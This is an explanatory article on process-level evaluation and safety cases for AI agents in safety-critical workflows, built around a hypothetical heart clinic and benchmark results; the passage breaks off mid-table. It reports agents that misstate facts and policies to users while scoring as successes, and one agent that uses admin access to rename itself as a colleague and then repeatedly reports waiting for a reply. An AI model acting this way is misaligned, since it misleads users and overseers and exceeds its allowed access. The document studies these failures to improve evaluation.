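# Process-Level Evaluation and Safety Cases for AI in Multi-Step Safety-Critical Workflows

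## Workflows, traces and safety cases: the basic ideas

Process-level evaluation checks how an AI system carries out a multi-step task as well as whether the result is correct. It matters most where a mistake can injure people or wreck equipment. Engineers in defence, aerospace and the railways already justify the safety of safety-critical systems with a structured argument called a safety case, and process-level evaluation can provide part of the evidence for one.

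An invented example will carry most of the definitions. A heart clinic uses an AI system to adjust medication between appointments. One patient takes 25 milligrams a day of spironolactone, a heart-failure drug that can push potassium in the blood dangerously high, and is due for an increase. The clinic's procedure has five steps:

1. Identify the patient.
2. Read the record, including recent blood tests and the list of current medicines.
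3. Check the new dose for interactions with those medicines.
4. Decide on the dose.
5. Write the order.

The system identifies the patient, reads the record, skips the interaction check, sets the dose at 50 milligrams and writes the order. This patient takes nothing that interacts with spironolactone, and a careful doctor who went through all five steps would have ordered the same dose. But the next patient takes potassium supplements, and if the system skips the check again, its order could put that patient in hospital.

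The clinic's procedure is a *workflow*, a task made of ordered steps, some of which depend on the results of others. The interaction check can only be as accurate as the medicine list from the second step. If the system picks the wrong patient at the start, it can do every later step correctly and still write a dangerous order.

The system is an *agent*, an AI model that chooses and carries out actions over several steps, usually through software tools such as a record search or an ordering form. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes most agents as running a loop: the agent observes the current state, reasons about what to do, acts, updates its memory and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. An agent can miss the interaction check because it chooses its next action afresh each time through the loop and may choose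 wrongly, whereas an ordinary program runs the check every time as part of a sequence written by a programmer.

Someone has to look at the *trace* to find out that the check went missing. The trace is the full record of the inputs the agent received, the text it produced and the actions it took during a run. Some papers call this a trajectory. The trace usually divides the work into smaller steps than the procedure does. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counts every call to the model or to a tool as a step, whereas the clinic's one step "read the record" might take a search, the opening of a document and a second search for a potassium result. An evaluator has to match the steps in the trace to the steps in the procedure.

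Some parts of a trace are also better evidence than others. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deciding when companies can deploy agents, sets the rule that any process requirement must rest on something observable, such as a retrieved source, a tool call or a change in the state of a system. For the clinic, a logged query to the interaction database would count, but a statement in the agent's output that it found no interactions would not, since a language model can write that without checking the database.

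### Outcome and process

*Task-level accuracy* is the share of runs that end in the correct final result, however the agent reached it. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents built for workplace tasks, sorts evaluations by what acceptance depends on: an answer, an artifact such as a file or a program, the resulting state of the environment, or the workflow as a whole. At the clinic, an evaluator could check whether the agent named the right dose, whether it produced a valid order form, or whether the patient's medication record now shows 50 milligrams. The run with the skipped check passes all three tests. In discussing evaluations that score only answers, the survey notes that a correct answer does not establish that the operations behind it were correct.

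*Process-level evaluation* assesses whether each step, and the order and links between steps, met stated requirements. Gritta and colleagues distinguish "what" the agent concluded from "how" it got there. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, ask "did the system behave acceptably throughout execution?" instead of whether the model answered correctly.

The word "stated" in the definition matters because an evaluator can mark the agent down for skipping the interaction check only if someone has already decided that the check is compulsory, that it must come before the decision on the dose, and that it must use the current medicine list. *Work Agents* likewise requires evaluations of a whole workflow to make clear which process constraints are conditions for acceptance. Otherwise, the evaluator will mark agents down for harmless differences, such as reading the blood tests before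 the medicine list.

Suppose now that the clinic runs the agent on four test patients, each of whom should end up on 50 milligrams.

| Run | What the agent did | Final order | Task-level score | Process-level finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Followed all five steps | Right | Pass | No fault |
| B | Ran the check, misread a blood test and ordered 100 milligrams | Wrong | Fail | Fault in reading the record |
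| C | Skipped the interaction check | Right | Pass | Required step missing |
| D | Opened the record of another patient with the same surname, saw at the order form that the birth dates did not match, went back and started again | Right | Pass | Fault in identifying the patient, corrected before the order |

Task-level accuracy is three out of four, or 75%. Only one run in four was free of faults.

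Run B produced a wrong result, which outcome scoring will catch if somebody knows the right answer. In run C, a wrong step led to a right result. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this a "corrupt success", a run that counts as successful although the agent broke a required rule or misreported something. Skipping a step is one way a faulty process can still reach a right result. Gritta and colleagues also mention flawed reasoning and errors that happen to cancel out.

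Run D, in which a later step caught an earlier mistake, is harder to judge. Opening a stranger's medical record is a breach of privacy, and going back does not undo it. But the clinic would want the agent to notice the mismatch and start again. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging the individual steps of tool-using agents, labels each step separately: +1 for an effective step, 0 for a reasonable one that makes little difference, and −1 for a harmful one. Finding and correcting an earlier error earns a +1. Under this scheme, the labels for run D would presumably show both the wrong record, as a −1, and the recovery, as a +1.

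It also matters why the agent caught the mistake. If the clinic's procedure requires comparing birth dates before every order, the clinic can test that comparison and rely on it. If the agent happened to notice the mistake, run D is more like run C than it appears, because the agent may not notice next time.

However, step labels can't record an omission, such as the one in run C, because they attach only to things the agent did. The evaluator can mark down the decision that followed, but to identify what was missing, they need a list of required steps to compare with the trace.

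A *failure mode* is a defined, recognisable way in which a step, or an exchange between agents, goes wrong. Examples are "skipped a required check", "used the wrong patient's record" and "reported a check that never took place". "The agent was careless" is too vague to count, because two people reading the same trace could disagree about whether it applies. When the definitions are precise enough for readers to agree on, the clinic can count how often each failure mode occurs and look for its cause. Skipped checks and invented checks may need different fixes, even when both lead to the same dose.

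### What makes a workflow safety-critical

A workflow is safety-critical when a mistake in it can hurt people or damage plant, meaning industrial equipment such as a reactor or a chemical works. Such mistakes are worse when they cannot be undone or when there is very little time to recover. If an office agent files an expense claim under the wrong code, an accountant can reverse the error next month. The clinic can cancel an order for spironolactone only until the patient swallows the tablet, and after that it can only treat the consequences. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that errors can also accumulate from one turn of the agent's loop to the next before anything visibly goes wrong.

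The time available for recovery largely determines when checks must happen. Koch and Wellbrock offer four criteria for judging whether a rule can work as a live control on an agent. The first three are whether software or a person can observe the event before or at the moment of action, whether the rule is clear enough for a machine to apply, and whether an intervention can come early enough to reduce the risk. The fourth is whether the records would allow someone to reconstruct the event later. A rule that fails one of the first three can still support an audit if the records are good.

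An audit is fine for expense claims, but at the clinic it would find the skipped check only after the patient had taken the drug. The rule "no order without a logged interaction check" does well on every criterion, since the ordering software can detect whether the query exists and hold the order if it doesn't. The rule "the dose must make clinical sense for this patient" is much harder to automate, and Koch and Wellbrock would leave a rule like that to human judgement.

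The question is pressing in 2026 because funders and developers now want agents to do this kind of work with less supervision. On 13 January, the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) announced ADVOCATE, a programme to build AI agents for managing heart disease (American Hospital Association, 2026). ARPA-H wants the agents to adjust medications autonomously while a second AI system oversees them, so the invented clinic is a fairly close match. It named the teams in September and has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year. Rahul Deo, the chief medical officer of one of the winning companies, said that before a system makes such decisions alone, "a physician must be able to ask what was checked and why", according to Hodson (2026), in *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care*. Utah is further along with a simpler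 task. In January it launched a pilot in which an AI chatbot renews prescriptions, as Perrone (2026) describes in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*. Nuclear power is at an earlier stage. In April, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, proposed a set of agents to help control-room operators follow procedures. They tested it on a simulator and left the final decision to the operator, arguing that most existing agents are designed to complete tasks rather than contain risk.

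### Hazards and safety cases

Safety engineers distinguish harm from a *hazard*, which is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some foreseeable conditions. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis, gives the example of a nuclear plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind, which engineers cannot control, so they treat the release as the hazard and work to prevent it.

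The clinic's hazard is a live order for a dose that is unsafe with the patient's other medicines. The skipped check is a possible cause of that hazard, and the handbook warns analysts against confusing the two. In run C the check was skipped but the hazard did not occur. If the patient had been taking potassium supplements, the same omission could have produced the hazard. Even then, a pharmacist might have refused to dispense the drug, or a blood test might have shown the potassium rising in time to prevent injury. An organisation that counts only injuries will therefore learn about its skipped checks very late. Counting wrong orders will reveal them somewhat sooner. With traces, it can also find skipped checks in runs where nothing bad followed, and there may be a great many of those.

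A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. This is close to the definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's standard Def Stan 00-56, which also requires the case to be compelling, comprehensible and valid. The argument covers only the stated use and setting, so a good case for an agent that adjusts spironolactone at a clinic where a pharmacist reviews every order would not justify using the same agent in an emergency department.

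Process-level evaluation supplies evidence, and the writers of the safety case must work out what that evidence has to show. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues hold that a safety argument must explain how the available evidence supports the overall claim. Suppose the clinic claims that its system will not issue an order that is unsafe with a patient's other medicines. A task-level accuracy of 99% would be weak support for that claim. Perhaps few of the test patients took anything that interacts with spironolactone, and every run like C would have been counted as a success. The clinic would do better to measure how often the agent ran the check before deciding, particularly for patients whose dose should have changed as a result. It would also want to know what happened to the order when the interaction database failed to respond.

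A process score is also hard to interpret without a claim for it to support. If an agent meets 92% of its requirements, the missing 8% might be untidy formatting or the interaction check. Once the clinic has written down its claim and the hazard it addresses, it can say which steps matter most and how often they may fail.

A perfect process score would not show that the workflow is safe, because the procedure itself can be wrong. If the interaction database lacks an entry for one of the patient's medicines, the agent can complete all five steps as required and still write an unsafe order. The *STPA Handbook* tells analysts not to assume that a system's specified functions and requirements are safe and correct, or that its human operators will behave as expected. The clinic's safety case would therefore need evidence about the database, the ordering software and the pharmacist as well as the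 agent.

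## How a correct final result can hide a faulty process

Task-level accuracy gives full credit to an agent that reached the right result by breaking a rule, as in the clinic's run C. It also combines failures with different causes and consequences, so two systems with similar scores can be dangerous in quite different ways. Most of the evidence on rule-breaking comes from customer service, which has many benchmarks with written policies. The clearest example of an average that combines several kinds of failure comes from a simulated nuclear reactor.

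### Right results by forbidden routes

In *Beyond Task Completion*, three researchers at the travel-technology company Amadeus present Procedure-Aware Evaluation, a method for finding corrupt successes. They first sort everything an agent does into reading (looking something up), writing (changing a record) and communicating (sending the user a message). An agent can read a record it isn't authorized to open, make a change that the rules forbid, or tell the user something false while leaving every record correct. An evaluator who checks only whether the agent called the right tools, in the right order and with the right inputs, will miss the false statement.

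In one of their examples, a passenger asks to move booking 123 from 5 March to 7 March. Changes within 24 hours are free, and later ones cost $50. The agent reads the booking, which shows a $200 fare to Los Angeles. It tells the passenger the date, the fare and the fee, and asks whether to go ahead. When the passenger agrees, the agent writes the new date to the database and confirms the change. Someone who checks only the database afterwards would see the same 7 March booking even if the agent had opened the booking before the passenger logged in, quoted a fare of $150, made the change without waiting for a yes, or said there was no fee when it had charged one.

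To find such faults, the researchers compare what the agent did and said with the written policy and the data its tools returned. They make four pass-or-fail comparisons, which they call integrity checks. The failures in this table come from airline runs that scored full marks on the result.

| Integrity check | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions obey the rules | Changed a passenger's destination airport, which the policy forbids |
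| Policy faithfulness | The agent's statements about the rules are true | Told a passenger about a 48-hour free cancellation window that does not exist |
| Execution consistency | The agent's account of its actions matches what it did | Got the passenger's agreement to a transfer and never made it |
| Data faithfulness | The facts and figures the agent reports match what its tools returned | Quoted a total of $282 when the tools implied $542 |

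A run that reaches the right result must pass six checks to keep its credit. Besides the four integrity checks, the researchers ask whether the agent respected the user's stated wishes (intent adherence) and whether it dealt with every direct question (question fulfilment). The gated score multiplies everything together:

gated success = task success × policy compliance × policy faithfulness × execution consistency × data faithfulness × intent adherence × question fulfilment

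Every term is either 1 or 0, so one failed check turns a success into a failure. Averaging the terms instead would let an agent make up for an unauthorised refund by answering questions well.

They tried the method on tau-bench, a widely used benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer under a written company policy. The retail tasks include requests such as cancelling orders and arranging returns, and the airline tasks involve booking, changing and cancelling flights. The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5, Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task. GPT-5 also judged the traces, including its own, though the researchers reviewed all 131 airline successes it had marked as corrupt and agreed on 124. The table shows success rates before and after gating, and pass^4, the probability that all four runs of a task succeed.

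| Model and tasks | Success | Gated success | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Kimi, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Mistral, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Kimi, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Mistral, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

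Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt. A shop choosing by ordinary success rates would have picked Mistral over Kimi, 0.68 to 0.61, but after gating Kimi leads 0.27 to 0.16. GPT-5 stays first, but its retail pass^4 falls from 0.58 to 0.24, so even the best of the three models could not reliably complete the same task four times without breaking a rule.

Some of the corrupt successes were serious. In one GPT-5 run, a caller complaining about a delayed flight claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but then transferred her to a human colleague with a summary describing her as Gold. The run got full marks because the benchmark tested only whether the agent had opened the profile and left the database unchanged. Because the summary appeared to confirm the caller's status, the colleague might well have paid her compensation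 she was not entitled to. The same fault could kill someone if the summary misreported a drug allergy instead of a membership tier. In a Kimi run, the agent moved a passenger to the right flights but told him that one of them left at 5 p.m., although the tool had returned 23:00.

The method disqualifies a whole run for any violation, so an unnecessary transfer to a human counts as much as a refund that the policy forbids. The researchers suggest weighting violations by risk in future. The policy checks also cover only written rules, but experienced nurses and reactor operators follow many unwritten ones, and an agent that breaks one of those will pass. The method also cannot detect bad reasoning that happens to produce correct actions and true statements.

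Because of faults in tau-bench itself, even a well-handled call can get the right score only by accident. In one run, a simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the airline's policy did not let her cancel. GPT-5 dealt with her well, apart from trying to transfer her after she had refused a transfer. It turned down the cancellation and two other requests that the policy ruled out, then offered her a new booking, which the policy allowed. She accepted, but her reply also contained the marker that ends the conversation, so GPT-5 could not make the booking. The run got full marks because the database had not changed. If GPT-5 had made the booking, it would have scored zero.

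### Later results

The three models in that study are no longer the newest, and two benchmarks from October 2026 give very different impressions of how common corrupt success is now. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) has 50 long tasks built from the procedures of a large payments company. A run is a strict success only if the agent reaches the customer's goal, meets process requirements such as getting approval before making a payment, and leaves protected records alone. Ordinary software, rather than a model judge, checks all of this against balances, receipts and event logs.

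Claude Opus 5 reached the goal in 64.0% of runs, and all of those runs were strict successes. GPT-6 Sol's success rate fell from 64.7% to 61.3% once the process counted, so about one in 20 of its successes was corrupt. The rate for Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, fell from 42.0% to 32.7%, so more than one in five of its successes were corrupt. On these figures, the best models rarely reach the goal by breaking a rule, and their main problem is that they often don't reach it.

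*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found far more corruption. It tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 but neither Claude Opus 5 nor GPT-6 Sol, on 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields such as banking, insurance and healthcare. In one task, a customer tells a bank about an error on an account. If the bank requires written confirmation, US rules oblige it to tell the customer so immediately and give the address. An agent can file the dispute correctly without mentioning this. Of 840 runs, 582 produced the right outcome, but 466 of those (80%) failed the process checks. Here too, the models ranked differently when process was also checked. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got the right outcome more often than GPT-5.4 (77.5% of runs against 64.2%) but passed both outcome and process checks less often (13.3% against 20.8%).

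Different models and tasks must explain some of the gap between the two benchmarks, but the definition of a violation also explains a good deal of it. Zhao and colleagues check transactions. Yu and colleagues also use a model judge to check the conversation for missing disclosures and misleading promises, and any failed item, however minor, fails the run. The judge alone rejected 329 of their 466 corrupt successes. Fixed rules caught the other 137, and if only those counted, the corrupt share would be about 24% instead of 80%.

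One of their experiments shows how much can depend on a few rules. When GPT-5.4 could submit forms itself, instead of leaving that to the surrounding software, only 0.83% of its runs passed both sets of checks. When the researchers rescored the same traces without the checks on how the agent submitted the form, the rate rose to 18.33%. Having too few rules can hide failures. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage customer records, counts a run as successful only if it passes every check declared for that task, and reports success rates from 64.32% to 83.60%. But if a task declares no check on improper disclosure, a leak of customer data will not lower the score. A rate of corrupt success therefore means little without the list of rules used to calculate it.

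### Different failures behind one average

Even if an evaluator checked every run against a perfect list of rules, a single pass rate would not show how the failed runs went wrong. *Failure Modes in LLM Agents for Safety-Critical Procedural Control*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, concerns agents that shut down a simulated nuclear reactor and bring it back to full power, a procedure with 26 steps and 66 control actions. *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same experiment, since the procedure, number of trials and completion figures match.

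The simulator, a training tool distributed by the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a small reactor with an electrical output of 45 megawatts. According to slides by Cha (2026), the agent first trips the reactor (shuts it down quickly) and confirms that the trip worked. It checks steam flow, pressure, heat and the substances that slow the chain reaction. Then it resets the trip, withdraws the control rods and dilutes the boron in the coolant until the chain reaction sustains itself (criticality). Finally, it raises the power and starts the turbine.

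The researchers compared two architectures, running 100 trials of each. In the first, one agent planned, checked and acted in one long conversation. In the second, a Planner looked up the procedure and drafted a plan, a Leader approved or rejected it, and an Executor carried out approved plans. Every agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the failure rates are weak evidence about agents in late 2026. The types of failure are more likely to still occur, because they come largely from how the researchers arranged the agents and their memory.

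Completion rose from 66.12% with one agent to 78.46% with three, but it isn't clear what these percentages count. Cha and colleagues define completion as the percentage of scenarios completed successfully, which would be a whole number for 100 trials. The figures do match the share of steps completed across all trials (1,719 and 2,040 out of 2,600). If the researchers counted this way, the three agents completed about 20 of the 26 steps in an average trial, and we can't tell from the 78.46% whether they brought the reactor back to full power in most trials or in very few.

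Most of the errors occurred in steps 14 to 26, from the approach to criticality onwards, where each step depends heavily on earlier ones. For the single agent, the main cause was *context overwriting*. The agent looked up the limits for a step and kept them in its one growing conversation, but as more material was added, the earlier limits effectively stopped influencing its actions.

In a *verification omission*, the agent carries on without making a check it should have made. The clinic's missing interaction check is this kind of fault, and withdrawing the control rods without confirming the trip reset would be another example.

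*Rejection deadlock* can occur only when one agent can veto another's plans. The Leader rejects a plan, the Planner revises it, and the cycle repeats until the system reaches its limit on attempts and stalls. Cha and colleagues attribute a substantial portion of the three-agent system's remaining failures to these deadlocks but don't give a count.

The ICML paper also defines *retrieval redundancy* as looking up the same material more often than necessary, which wastes resources but isn't an error in itself. The single agent averaged 61.24 look-ups per trial, while the three agents together averaged 12.08 because they shared what the Planner had found. The single agent still lost track of the procedure's limits despite consulting it five times as often, so frequent look-ups don't prove that an agent is following the text.

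The Leader's veto stopped some bad plans before they reached the simulator, but it also caused the stalls. During a planned restart, a stall may only mean that a human operator has to take over. If the plant needs action within minutes, waiting could be the worst option. An agent that loses track of a limit, such as one on pressure, is dangerous in either case because it keeps issuing commands as though nothing were wrong. An engineer could deal with stalls by calling a human after the second or third rejection. That wouldn't help an agent that has lost track of a limit, but showing it the relevant limits again before every step might. An engineer couldn't identify either remedy from the 12-point rise in completion.

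An average can also hide a case where the agent does harm. *OperAItor* (2026) reports tests of agents that respond to faults in a chemical process. When a single pump failed, the plant could generally recover if the agent identified the pump and started the spare. In another scenario, a drum was leaking, and an agent working without any validation of its actions lowered the drum's target level. That drew out more liquid, and the plant shut down after about 23 minutes, compared with about 46 minutes with no agent.

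*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests agents on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit and sorts the faults in all 557 failed runs by four models into six types. In one run, Qwen3.7-Max read a warning of an electrical fire and declared its work finished on the next turn. In another run of the same scenario, DeepSeek-V4-Pro left the standby battery off while restoring electrical power, reasoning that the fire procedure had required it to be off, though that instruction no longer applied. The success rate counts each run as one failure, but a fix for ignoring warnings would probably not stop a model from following outdated instructions.

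### When a good result is enough

The argument that only the outcome matters, such as the right dose or a safe landing, has some merit. Human experts often take shortcuts, and an evaluator with a rigid list of steps can penalise an agent for finding a better route. Zhao and colleagues avoid that problem by testing conditions, such as whether approval came before payment, instead of comparing each run with a reference solution. Some violations also do no damage. In eight of Qwen3.8-27B's 14 corrupt successes in their tests, the agent tried to carry out an operation before getting approval and the system blocked it.

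Checking results would be enough if the score covered every result that matters and the tests matched the conditions of use. The first condition fails more often than one might expect. The caller's false Gold status was also a result, but tau-bench didn't score it. Final scores can also miss violations of limits that must hold throughout a task. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an account that holds $60 and must never fall below $20. The agent pays a $60 bill, which empties the account, and later refunds bring the balance back above $20 by the end. Four runs by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke a reserve limit and recovered in this way. A reserve exists to cover unexpected payments, and if none comes due while the account is empty, the final balance doesn't reveal the breach. Temperature and pressure limits in a reactor are similar, except that a later correction can't undo damage to the equipment.

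A skipped check is so deceptive because of the second condition, that tests match use. Suppose the heart clinic's agent skips the interaction check in half its runs, regardless of the patient, and does everything else correctly. Skipping the check leads to a wrong order only when the patient's other medicines should have changed the dose, so the share of wrong orders is the share of runs with a skipped check multiplied by the share of such patients. If 1% of the test patients need a changed dose, 0.5% of the orders will be wrong and task-level accuracy will be 99.5%.

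Now the clinic starts treating older people who take more medicines, and 20% of them need a different dose. The agent behaves as before, but 10% of its orders are now wrong. The 99.5% was a correct measurement, but it depended on the patients as much as on the agent. Reading the traces of the original tests would have shown that the check was missing in half of them, even though only one run in 200 ended in a wrong dose.

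Real agents are unlikely to skip checks at a constant rate. An agent might be more careful when the medicine list contains something obviously dangerous. But it might also lose track of the check more often when the record is long, and patients with long records tend to need the check most. Outcome scores on straightforward patients can't show which of these happens.

The outcome also depends on conditions in the case of the leaking drum. Lowering the target level in a sound drum would probably do little harm, so tests without a leak would not reveal whether an agent checks for one before lowering the level.

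Scoring only the outcome is a sensible way to save effort on expense claims. For prescriptions or reactor restarts, testers could rely on it only if their tests included every condition in which a skipped check matters, each about as often as it occurs in use. Testers who can list those conditions already know which checks are necessary, so they might as well look for those checks in the trace.

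## How errors enter a workflow and spread

In a workflow, an agent usually relies on the results of its earlier steps without rechecking them. If the heart clinic's agent leaves potassium supplements off a patient's medicine list, it can run the interaction check exactly as required and still find no interaction. The list, the clean interaction report and the dose in the trace will then be consistent with one another, and a reviewer who reads only the last two steps will see nothing wrong. In the simulated reactor restart, most errors came in the later steps, which depend heavily on earlier ones.

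*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent, which had administrator access to the company chat, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up in the directory, then sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, each time relying on the false assumption that Turner had received the question.

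### The decisive error

An engineer who wants to repair such a run needs to know which step to change. The *decisive error* is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, give a formal version. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. For a failed run R, let R(t) be the run that would have followed if the agent had got step t right. Then:

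decisive error = the smallest t for which Z(R(t)) = 0

The definition is counterfactual, because R(t) never took place. A trace records what the agent did after its mistake, not what it would have done otherwise. The direct test is to correct the step and let the agent continue from there. But agents vary from run to run, so one success after a correction may be luck. A tester should therefore compare several reruns with the correction against several without it, which takes time and money even in a simulator and is impossible with a real patient.

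Several steps can pass the test. At the clinic, the agent could have avoided the wrong dose by reading the medicine list properly, by comparing the list with pharmacy records before the interaction check, or by noticing a high potassium result before it settled on the dose. Choosing the earliest step simplifies scoring because it gives a single answer, but that step may not be the best place for a repair. The clinic might find it easier to add a reliable check just before the order than to make the agent read every record perfectly.

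A run may also have no step that passes. If the agent misses the supplements and separately misreads the patient's kidney function, and either mistake alone leads to a bad dose, correcting only one will not prevent the failure. This may be fairly common. Wang, Wen and colleagues found a second, causally independent fault that also reached the failure in 34 of 95 failed runs.

Responsibility can be unclear even when the sequence of events is known. In one log that Wang, Wu and colleagues discuss, the task called for a place within a five-minute walk. The coordinating agent handed over the work at step 14, the web-browsing agent ignored the limit at step 16, and the violation became apparent at step 19. The fault may lie with the browsing agent, or the coordinator may have passed on the requirement badly.

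### Agreement without checking

One remedy is to have several agents examine the same case, so that one can catch another's mistake. Zhu, Gu and colleagues tested how well this works in medicine, using a method they call MedAgentAudit (*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, first posted October 2025, revised 2026).

The study began with 3,600 logs from six multi-agent designs. One design, MedAgents, recruits specialist agents for each case. A coordinating agent combines their opinions into a report, which the specialists review until they agree or run out of rounds. In another, ReConcile, agents discuss the case as equals and then vote, with more weight given to the more confident agents. A language model proposed failure labels for 720 of the logs, and two clinical experts consolidated these labels into ten failure modes. Two experts then reviewed 360 more logs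 and found no new failure modes.

In the main experiment, each design answered 100 questions from each of six medical question sets, using four different models per set, for a total of 14,400 cases. Three sets were text only and three used scans or pathology images. An AI auditor, which the researchers had compared with clinicians on 400 samples, checked for the ten failures at fixed points in each run.

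| Stage | Failure mode | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | Reporting something that the text or image does not support | 16.63% |
| Reading the case | Ignoring the image, or avoiding the question about it | 4.59% |
| Discussion | Recruiting the wrong specialists | 22.71% |
| Discussion | Giving generic reasoning in a specialist role | 42.73% |
| Discussion | Repeating initial views | 98.42% |
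| Discussion | Leaving conflicting claims unresolved | 9.33% |
| Decision | Suppressing a correct minority view | 5.11% |
| Decision | Trusting a role or style instead of evidence (authority bias) | 28.76% |
| Decision | Overlooking contradictory reasons for the same answer | 5.48% |
| Decision | Changing position between rounds without new information | 18.53% |

The denominators differ because some designs lack some of the steps. For instance, only two of the six designs recruit specialists case by case, and one of those two sends easy questions to a single agent, so there was no collaboration to audit in those cases.

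A pathology case shows how an unsupported observation spreads. One agent chose the correct answer, A, but described the specimen label in the image as a "surgical clamp" and the picture as a surgical scene. The other agents adopted this description, and all the agents eventually agreed on B. An evaluator who checked only the first agent's answer would have passed the step that caused the failure.

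The 16.63% average combines very different rates across models. On image questions, the auditor found unsupported observations in 58.05% of cases run on the small model Qwen-3VL and 8.35% of those run on Gemini-3-Flash. The auditor was itself Gemini-3-Flash, so it may have missed errors of the kind it makes. On text questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 1.11%.

Authority bias occurs when the deciding agent accepts a claim because of who made it, or because it is long and full of jargon, without checking the case. In one run about a pelvic CT scan, two specialists stuck to answer A, but the coordinating agent followed an agent labelled "Radiology" and chose B. Every agent in a run used the same underlying model, so the label gave that agent a role but no extra knowledge. Agents built on one model may share its blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent doctors.

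The rate of authority bias rose from 35.30% of first-round syntheses to 63.23% in the second round and 68.75% in the third. This rise can't establish that agents become more deferential the longer they talk, because they go to another round only when they still disagree. The published percentages imply roughly 4,800 syntheses in the first round and only 96 in the third, and those 96 difficult cases might have had a high rate from the start.

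The 5.11% rate for suppressed minority views probably makes the problem look smaller than it is, because the denominator includes every case in which the agents agreed from the beginning. The failure can occur only when some agent has the right answer and the majority has the wrong one, so a correct dissenter's chance of being overruled is higher than 5.11%. The rate was between 17.42% and 18.75% at synthesis and decision steps in the second and third rounds, where disagreement is concentrated.

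The auditor flagged repeated views in 98.42% of cases, so this flag can't help anyone separate good runs from bad ones. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, the designs got between 90% and 95% right with the three stronger models, yet the auditor flagged 99.02% of the cases. Repeating the first answer does no harm if it is right and there is nothing to add. The counting rule also raises the figure, since one flagged step is enough to flag a case and the average case had more than three audited steps.

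The per-step rate, 86.89%, leaves more room for comparison. In a design called HealthcareAgent, the auditor flagged 41.22% of steps with GPT-5.2 and 83.94% with Gemini-3-Flash, so some models evidently add more than others when they review. The case-level figure is still useful as a warning against counting three agreeing agents as three separate examinations of the patient. To learn how dangerous the repetition is, Zhu and colleagues would need to count how often agents repeated a wrong view when the case contained evidence against it.

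Collaboration also did not reliably improve the answers. With GPT-5.2 on questions about medical research papers, the model alone scored 77%, while the six collaborative designs scored 67% to 72%. With Gemini-3-Flash on one set of radiology questions, all six designs scored higher than the model alone.

### Separating root errors from inherited ones

If one bad medicine list leads to a bad check and a bad dose, an evaluator who scores the steps separately will report three failures and won't know where to start. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *AgentEval*, address this by recording which steps depend on which. They represent a run as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which arrows lead from each step to the steps that use its output and never form a loop. The procedure, published in April 2026, works as follows:

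1. Build the graph from the trace, and put the steps in an order in which each one comes after the steps it depends on.
2. Give a model judge the step's output and the earlier outputs that fed into it. The judge scores the step from 1 to 5 on criteria for its type, such as planning, choosing a tool or writing up a result.
3. If the score is below the threshold for that type, mark the step as failed and look at the steps that feed directly into it.
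4. If none of those failed, label the step a root error. If any did, label it inherited, and trace it to the one with the lowest score.

Here is how that might look at the clinic, with invented scores and a threshold of 3.

| Step | Depends on | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifies the right patient | – | 5 | Passed |
| 2. Reads only the first page of the medicine list | 1 | 1 | Root error |
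| 3. Runs the interaction check without noticing that the list is incomplete | 2 | 2 | Inherited from step 2 |
| 4. Sets the dose on the strength of the list and the check | 2, 3 | 2 | Inherited from step 2 |
| 5. Copies the dose correctly into the order | 4 | 5 | Passed |

Step 5 passes because the judge scores most steps against the information each step received. Otherwise every step after a mistake would fail, including those the agent carried out properly.

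The labelling rule is a shortcut and can mislabel errors. It counts every failed step with a failed parent as inherited, even if the agent made a new mistake there. If the agent also misread a blood test at step 4, the table would look the same, but the dose would still be wrong after an engineer fixed the medicine list. The rule also checks only one link back, so if an error passes through a step with a good score and causes a later step to fail, that failure will look like a new root error.

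Guo and colleagues tested the method on 450 cases from three workflows that companies had in production: customer service, data analysis and document processing. For 150 of these cases, experts rated all 987 steps and judged 195 to be failures. The table compares AgentEval with three alternatives on those 150 cases.

| Method | Share of failed steps found | False positive rate | Root causes identified correctly |
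|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sees only the final output | 41% | 8% | – |
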